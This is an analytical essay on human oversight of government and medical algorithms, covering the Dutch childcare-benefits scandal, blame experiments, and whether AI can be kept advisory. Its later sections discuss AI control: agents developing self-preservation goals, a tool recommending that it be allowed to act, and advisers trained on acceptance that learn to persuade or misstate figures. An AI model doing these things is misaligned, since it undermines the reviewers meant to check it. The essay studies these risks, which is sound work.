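Suppose an auditor finds that a benefits tool wrongly recommends refusing 2% of applicants, and the agency replies that a caseworker reviews every refusal. That review is a good safeguard if caseworkers catch most of the errors. If they catch few, the agency has reassured its critics without protecting applicants, and it may keep a tool it would otherwise have repaired or dropped.

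### Green's argument

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human oversight policies help protect faulty tools from challenge. He collected 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, court rulings and manuals for disputed risk tools, and sorted them by the kind of human oversight they call for.

| What the document does | Number | Green's objection |
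|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | An agency can escape with a nominal reviewer, and people already make the final decision in most high-stakes cases |
| Stresses that staff keep their discretion | 14 | Staff who are free to override a tool usually do so in the wrong cases |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients either don't improve decisions or are very hard to achieve |

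The objections rest on research into automation bias and overrides, much of it similar to the experiments described earlier. In one field study that Green cites, police in London judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. He also thinks the task itself is unreasonable, because agencies adopt algorithms that they believe predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to spot the bad predictions. He considers this harder than making a prediction oneself. That claim is too strong as a general rule, since some advice is quick to check, but it seems right for a bare risk score.

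Green concludes from the weakness of human review that human oversight policies legitimise faulty tools. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But scores are useful only if they change some sentences, and when they do, the court's worries about accuracy and due process apply again. If the court didn't trust the scores enough to let them determine sentences, it needed evidence that judges could correct them, and it had very little.

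Human review also lets an agency both praise a tool and play it down. Austria's employment service defended an algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people objected.

The last step in Green's argument concerns blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief was partly right, since a detective who relies on such a match has done a poor job. But the detective had not chosen the system, and his superiors disciplined him and the commanding officer.

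Green goes further, arguing that even excellent reviewers would legitimise unjust tools by making it harder for critics to object. This is a weak argument against oversight in particular, because better engineering also removes a reason to object, and critics can still attack a tool's purpose.

### Justifying a tool before adopting it

Green proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify a tool and get public approval before using it. He doesn't want algorithms to decide without human reviewers.

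The agency first asks whether the use is acceptable, since some uses would be banned. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. The algorithm can do most or all of the work if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only where research shows that it helps.

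An agency that plans to rely on human reviewers has to show that they can oversee the tool effectively. Green suggests testing the tool with laypeople in a laboratory, then with practitioners, and tracking overrides after launch. Until the agency produces such evidence, everyone should assume that its oversight doesn't work.

The agency then publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has done something similar for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments publish a report on each proposed system, and the city council discusses it in an open meeting before approving or rejecting the proposal.

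Under Green's procedure, leaders who have signed a justification for a tool will find it harder to blame a caseworker later. But agencies would write their own reports, and good results before launch can mislead. Amsterdam's welfare tool looked fairer and more accurate than caseworkers until the pilot, so it might well have won approval. A council's vote could also give a bad tool more legitimacy than any caseworker's signature.

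### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, even though she had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation.

Her examples come mostly from older automation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. No instrument in the control room directly showed the cooling water level, and the indirect reading the operators relied on was wrong. Early headlines still attributed the accident mainly to human error.

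The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, is a harder case because the pilots made a basic mistake. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose until the plane stalled. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only later that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

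Certification rules can build this way of assigning blame into a system. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the required time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the failure can only be counted as the pilot's. A medical software provider can do much the same by writing in the manual that clinicians must verify every recommendation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives an example in which a chatbot recommends an unsuitable medicine and people blame the nurse for not catching the error.

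People blamed for failing to oversee a tool can face legal consequences. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off. The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, according to the EDPS. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was clearly at fault, but so were the people who designed a test that depended on one person staying alert for hours.

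Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, software errors caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. Press reports blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and that investigators had months to find it before the accidents became widely known. People who review a decision-support tool's advice are in a different position from those technicians, because they usually could have rejected it. Elish writes about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and a handful of famous accidents can't show how often the wrong person is blamed.

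### Experiments on blame and trust

In a study from *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), 302 people imagined processing bank loans with a teammate and then learning that the team had discriminated against applicants. The story did not indicate who was at fault. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated their own responsibility at 47.8 when the teammate was an AI and 40.8 when it was a person. The gaps were 9 to 14 points in three further studies, two of which also measured somebody else's responsibility. Participants seemed to think an AI had less freedom than a person to act otherwise.

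Some of this shift is reasonable, because software can't apologise or pay compensation. It becomes a problem if people blame only the nearest person and not whoever chose the software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% blamed the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again.

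Part of the blame shifted to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated the shift. None of the accidents involved a government agency, but the possibility that victims get blamed matters in benefits cases, where an agency can easily mistake its own error for a claimant's fraud.

Reviewers may feel less responsible than outsiders think they are. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but for some participants an AI had disabled all but four, two or one. The last emergency always ended in a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while having two, four or six made no clear difference. All participants could also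 reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

Participants left with a single action also made the best decisions, because the AI had removed the bad options. A deployer that narrows a reviewer's choices may therefore gain accuracy but lose the reviewer's sense of responsibility, which was part of the reason for having a reviewer. Outsiders could then blame a reviewer who doesn't feel that the decision was hers, though none of these experiments measured both blame and the reviewer's sense of responsibility.

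People seem to trust AI more when a human is involved, whether or not that person improves the outcome. In-Mind's review article *Human oversight of AI* finds strong evidence that human involvement makes people more willing to accept AI, but only limited evidence that it makes AI safer. People may assume that a doctor can explain the AI's advice or be persuaded not to follow it. The review's findings fit the Swiss experiment, in which people used recommendations more when they could change them, but predictions became slightly worse. These studies did not examine whether human oversight leads people to defend a tool with a known fault, which is different from accepting a new one.

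### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of many working parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a model that the tax administration's benefits department used from 2013 to choose which applications staff should check. The model learned from correct and incorrect past applications, gave each new one a risk score, and treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Applications with the highest scores went to a caseworker.

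The caseworker knew that the model had selected the application but not why. She could ask for contracts and proof of payment, but she couldn't see that the applicant's nationality had raised the score.

If she found something missing, the consequences could be ruinous. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and if they couldn't prove they had paid all of their share, the department could reclaim the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the state covered 80% of it, and a mother could prove she had paid €1,500 of her €2,000 share. Under a proportional rule, the state would have covered 80% of €9,500, or €7,600, and the mother would have owed €400. The department could instead reclaim the full €8,000 benefit.

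Better review of the paperwork would not have prevented this. A caseworker who made no errors would have noticed the missing €500 and, following the rules, demanded everything back. Until October 2019, parents who appealed lost because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the department's reading of the law. The department also accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable payment plan. In 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, warned that it had acted wrongly in a large group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

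The practice ended only after outsiders challenged it. The National Ombudsman criticised the department in 2017. A lawyer for the parents, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing for documents. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Around 40,000 parents have since qualified as victims.

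The model was only part of the cause. It influenced who got checked, and the Dutch data protection authority found its use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. But parliament had passed a benefits law without a hardship clause, the department interpreted it harshly, and the court accepted that interpretation. Some of the worst cases also began without the model, when a fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childminding agency. If the department hadn't used the model, it would probably have checked other families and ruined some of them. Under a proportional rule, the model would still have discriminated, but many debts would have been a few hundred euros.

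The scandal therefore supports only some of Green's argument. The caseworkers' review clearly failed to expose a discriminatory model. However, the public hardly knew about the model for most of the time it was in use, so the caseworkers can't have done much to reassure people about it. Green's remedy might also have failed. Prior testing could have revealed the effect of nationality, but in 2013 Dutch politicians were demanding tougher action on benefit fraud, and the policy might have passed a public vote. The blame doesn't follow Elish's pattern, since it fell first on the parents and eventually on ministers.

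### What a duty of review is good for

Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. He acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors, which they could do because they had information it lacked. Their success supports his demand for evidence before adoption more than it supports a general distrust of reviewers.

A duty of review can also help people challenge a tool. Twelve of the laws in Green's survey give people a right to have a person reconsider an automated decision. The Dutch authority could fine Uber for automated deactivations because the law required human involvement and the authority found none. When officials have to record their reasons, a court also has something to examine. Green replies that these rights put the burden on people who have already suffered harm, and that many lack the knowledge or money to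 use them. The Dutch parents did appeal, often for years, but the department blacked out much of the text in the files it finally released. A signed review can make an appeal harder if the judge takes it as proof that somebody considered the case.

Dropping a faulty tool helps only if what replaces it is better. The benefits example at the start compared 100 wrongful refusals if the agency scrapped its tool after a year with 210 over three years if it kept the tool and added reviewers. It left out the wrongful refusals caseworkers would make without the tool. If they make R a year, scrapping the tool leads to 100 + 2R over the same three years, which equals 210 when R is 55. If R is 40, the reviewers have helped to keep a harmful tool in use. If R is 80, keeping it was the better choice. An agency has to measure R because it can't assume that unaided caseworkers are better or worse than the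 tool. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased themselves but no less accurate than the model.

### Testing whether review keeps bad tools in use

Researchers have shown that human review is often weak. Green has documented vendors, agencies and courts defending disputed tools by citing human discretion. He infers that they would have dropped those tools without this defence, but his survey contains no data on how long any tool stayed in use.

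The contrast between England's 2020 exam grades and Australia's Robodebt scheme seems to favour him, but differences in how people received and could check their results could alone explain why the English scheme collapsed so much faster. England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to EDPS. No official had reviewed each student's result, and the government abandoned the algorithm four days after publishing the A-level grades. Robodebt, in which staff formally checked the notices, lasted about three years. However, the exam results reached hundreds of thousands of students on one morning, and each student had a teacher's prediction for comparison, while welfare recipients got their letters one at a time.

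A change in the law allows a better comparison, because Britain now permits fully automated decisions more widely than EU countries do. Researchers could follow similar tools in British and EU agencies, before and after the change, and measure how long each faulty tool stayed in use. They would have to find the faults by auditing a random sample of tools themselves, because agencies with good reviewers would report more faults and so look worse.

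Such a study would need many faulty tools. Suppose agencies withdraw or repair half of them within two years where the law doesn't require review, and 30% where it does. Researchers would need about 90 faulty tools in each group to detect the difference reliably, according to the sample-size formula for monitoring, so they would probably have to combine data from several countries.

An experiment would be quicker, though less realistic. Researchers could give several hundred councillors and agency managers the same audit of a faulty tool and ask whether to suspend it. One group would read that the tool decides alone, a second that a caseworker reviews every recommendation, and a third that a caseworker reviews every recommendation but catches only one error in ten. The second group might reasonably be less willing than the first to suspend the tool, since review could be catching most of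 the errors. If the third group is as reluctant as the second, the mere presence of a reviewer protects the tool. If the third group is nearly as willing to suspend it as the first, agencies could remove much of that protection by publishing what share of errors their reviewers catch.

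## Whether AI systems can be kept in an advisory role

A reviewer can protect people only while a tool needs her approval, and a deployer can often remove that requirement by reconfiguring the system. Researchers worried about AI far more capable than today's have debated for over a decade whether such systems could be limited to giving advice. Much of that debate also applies to a tool that ranks benefit claims.

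### Three proposals for AI that does not act

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a non-profit's plan to give a future superintelligent AI a goal compatible with human values. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 experts had checked the design. He argued that a small mistake would be enough and that nobody could test the plan first.

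Holden Karnofsky suggested building tools instead of agents. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the action. Karnofsky meant this to remove the risk of an unstoppable system pursuing a slightly wrong goal. He also saw no reason to expect such a tool to deceive its user, because it isn't instructed to bring anything about.

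In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes many separate AI services, each with a bounded task such as translation or engineering design. He wants to avoid a single general agent that improves itself and pursues a goal as broad as curing cancer by any means available. His services may act within their tasks, so his proposal is less restrictive than Karnofsky's, but people still make the broad choices.

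Drexler also argues that developers can optimise advice without optimising it for acceptance. Suppose treatment A works for 70% of patients and treatment B for 60%. Doctors who hear the true figures choose A 80% of the time, so 68% of patients recover. If the adviser falsely puts B at 30%, doctors choose A 99% of the time, and 69.9% recover. Training that rewards the adviser for recoveries would therefore favour the false figure. Training that scores its forecast for each treatment would not, because a forecast of 30% would score worse than 60% across the patients given B. The false figure helps patients in this example, but it would steer doctors towards A just as strongly if the adviser were mistaken about A.

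Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, fear that current training methods will produce agents with unintended goals, including self-preservation, and that people could permanently lose control of them. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its training would not depend on what its answers cause people to do. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, it could predict what would happen if its answers had no influence. For a patient with sepsis, it would estimate the risk if nobody saw its score. A doctor deciding on treatment needs that estimate, but a hospital can't check it directly if its doctors act on the scores.

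The paper sets out a research plan, not a finished system, and one planned use goes beyond advice. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if the risk was within a limit that people had set. If the guardrail's verdict stands unless somebody intervenes, the system is making the decision, even if it has no goals. Bengio and colleagues also accept that somebody could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to reach a goal and telling it what happened. They therefore want security measures and laws as well as a safe design.

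### Why competition favours agents

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that advisory AI will lose out to AI that acts. One reason is speed. Suppose a tool assesses a benefit claim in one second and a person then takes ten minutes to review it. Making the tool ten times faster would cut the total from 601 seconds to 600.1, while removing the reviewer would cut it to one second. The better and faster the tool becomes, the more of the remaining delay and cost comes from the reviewer.

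Branwen's other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to collect or run an experiment, while a tool works with the data people give it. An agent can also do everything a tool can by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool. The argument is fairly convincing about capability, but it doesn't consider who is harmed when an experiment goes wrong.

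The pressure to move an AI beyond an advisory role could even come from the AI's own advice. *Tools want to become agents* points out that an AI asked for the best plan would consider all of its owner's resources, and that one of the most useful is the AI itself. It might therefore recommend that its owner let it act.

Karnofsky considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought anyone doing so would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that security measures should be used to stop them. Such measures work better against a reckless laboratory than against thousands of employers who each remove a human reviewer to save money.

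Drexler expects competition to push people to hand only urgent decisions to AI systems, such as launching a defensive missile or trading shares. For strategic decisions people have time to think, and a system that could make an excellent decision could offer them excellent options instead. That seems right for a cabinet or a company board, but most decision-support tools handle decisions that are neither urgent nor strategic. A benefits agency that receives 400 claims a day may hand those decisions over to save on reviewers' pay, even though it has time to review each claim.

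Deployment in 2025 and 2026 supports Branwen most clearly in software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and agents have improved since. Programmers can test an agent's work and restore an earlier version if it fails, so mistakes are often easy to undo. Some programmers still approve each step, but a person can do this without really deciding anything. Lumbroso (2026) notes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that several coding agents ask for permission to run commands that the user cannot realistically assess in the time available. Increasingly, a second model vets such requests.

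Medicine has been slower to let AI act on its own. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both say that AI should support doctors, and Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists liability, regulation and payment rules as barriers to testing AI without doctors. Still, a 2023 trial showed an advantage of letting AI act. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor's approval, after doctors have checked the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

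These cases fit Branwen's caveat that law and fear of rare disasters can slow the change without removing the pressure for it. Europe's rules on automated decisions and California's rule on dismissals give employers a reason to keep paying reviewers, while Britain has relaxed its rules. But a few examples can't show how often deployers have turned advisory tools into ones that act.

### Persuasion without action

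An adviser that never acts can still have great influence. Branwen points out that so many drivers follow apps like Google Maps that the directions change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. An adviser that can give arguments for its advice may influence each person more than a navigation app does.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied AI and human persuasion in four experiments at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues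 and had about eight paid hours to research them. Top performers could win up to £1,000, but the bonus for randomly recruited persuaders was £10.

| Persuader | Extra shift in agreement compared with a neutral chat, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
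| AI | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p compared with a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When limited to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

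Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is somewhat reassuring for elections, but it would not help someone refused bail, because a judge needs to stay persuaded only until she signs the order.

The researchers instructed the AI to persuade members of the public about politics, so the results don't carry over directly to reviewers. A doctor reading advice about her own patient knows more about the subject, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). Still, a developer that trains a tool on how often reviewers accept its advice rewards persuasion, even if unintentionally. A deployer can avoid this by not using acceptance as a measure of quality. Keeping recommendations short might also help,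 but the experiment limited the length and speed of the AI's messages together, so it doesn't show the effect of limiting length alone.

### Gradual dependence

An adviser can also gain influence without persuading anybody. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps that can each look sensible to whoever takes them, even without hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. All three serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy, vote and cooperate. If AI does more of this, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

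*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair objection to predictions about humanity as a whole, but a single agency can become dependent on a mediocre tool that never improves. Suppose an agency receives 400 claims a day and has nine reviewers, who can each check up to 48. As they come to trust the tool, the agency leaves posts unfilled until two reviewers remain. If somebody then finds a serious fault and switches the tool off, the two can check 96 claims a day, and after 20 working days about 6,000 people are waiting for a decision.

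The managers in this example still have every formal power they started with, and the two remaining reviewers may be as skilled as ever. But stopping the tool would now delay thousands of payments, so the managers will be tempted to tolerate the fault. Loss of skill would make the problem worse.

### The case for removing the reviewer

If a tool is more accurate on its own, keeping a person in the process may harm the people that oversight is meant to protect. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) gave early evidence of this from a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, although the researchers had written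 a careful prompt for that test, while the doctors using GPT-4 had to write their own.

The model is now very old, and the argument has become bolder. In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and two co-authors predict that autonomous AI could be ready for some, maybe many, clinical tasks by 2030. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors, having doctors correct it is likely to make care worse. Medical Economics reports the comparisons they cite:

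- OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.
- A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis in 56 difficult cases about four times as often as doctors did, at 19.1% lower cost per case. The doctors had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access.
- A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors working with AI did not outperform AI alone.

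The joint-accuracy formula supports the general point for very accurate tools. But the 2025 review, as reported, supports a weaker conclusion than the essay's, because a team that fails to outperform the AI alone may perform just as well. Two of the four authors also have a financial interest in medical AI. One runs the company Curai Health, and the other has invested in it and in OpenAI.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, as the essay acknowledges. In a written case, someone has already chosen which facts to include, and the doctor and the AI read the same text, so the doctor loses a reviewer's main advantage, which is having information the tool lacks. This objection is weaker than it was in 2024, because some AI systems now collect information themselves. In 159 simulated consultations, evaluators rated Google's AMIE favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's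 complaint, compared with 50% for doctors. But the patients were actors following scripts, and a real patient may be frightened and leave out symptoms.

High average accuracy can also hide rare but serious errors. If doctors check 250 prescription renewals and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Over 100,000 renewals a year, that would be 1,200 serious errors. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, doctors would have to check about 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error. A doctor who must approve every renewal may miss such rare errors because her attention fades. Permanent random checks and a quick way to stop the system might protect patients better.

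Somebody also has to be accountable for the decision. A patient who is harmed needs a person or organisation that can explain what happened, correct it and pay compensation. This doesn't require a doctor to approve each case. The hospital can be liable if it chose the system, set its limits and could have stopped it, and that would be fairer than blaming a doctor who had 20 seconds to check the system's advice. For a few decisions, people may want a human to decide however accurate the system is, as governments have promised for nuclear weapons.

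Removing the human reviewer is therefore easiest to defend for frequent, reversible decisions where trials in ordinary practice have shown that the people affected have better outcomes when the AI decides alone. Renewing a long-standing prescription might qualify. Refusing a patient an operation would need much stronger evidence, and the patient would still need a person to appeal to.

### Whether advisory use builds control or dependence

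A period of advisory use could prepare an organisation to control more powerful AI, because staff learn how the tool fails, the deployer collects data on outcomes, and managers practise withdrawing the tool. Karnofsky expected people to extend an AI's autonomy by dropping particular steps of human review, at least for data collection, once it was clear that the steps worked as intended.

The same period could instead make control nominal. Approvals pile up, managers read them as proof of reliability, and the organisation loses the staff it would need to work without the tool. From outside, the two can look identical for years, because in both a person signs each decision and the deployer gradually removes reviewers. These observations would help to tell them apart:

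| Observation | If control is growing | If dependence is growing |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer switches the tool off for a week | Staff handle the urgent cases about as accurately as before | Urgent cases wait, or errors rise sharply |
| Somebody finds a serious fault | The deployer repairs or withdraws the tool within weeks | The tool stays in use because nothing can replace it |
| The deployer plants errors every year | Reviewers keep catching a similar share | They catch fewer each year |
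| The deployer removes a step of review | It cites outcomes or independent checks | It cites the number of past approvals |
| A second person reads the reviewer's reasons | She can predict how a changed fact would alter the decision | She can't |

The last row adapts a test that Lumbroso proposes for AI agents. The record of each important choice should include the condition that would have reversed it. If an officer writes that she refused a claim because the applicant's savings exceeded the limit, a colleague can predict that she would approve it with lower savings, and an auditor can check by giving her such a case. They couldn't do this if she had written only "I agree with the assessment." Lumbroso illustrates the idea mainly with his own projects and has no controlled evidence that it improves oversight.

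A bad result in one row can have an innocent explanation. A hospital may struggle without an excellent tool, just as it would without electricity, and it may be right to accept that dependence if it has a backup. A bad result in the second row is harder to excuse. Amsterdam stopped its welfare tool within months of seeing poor results, while the Dutch probation service kept using its tool for more than five years after researchers warned about it. To learn which response is more common, researchers would have to follow many organisations for several years, including those whose tools seem to be working well.
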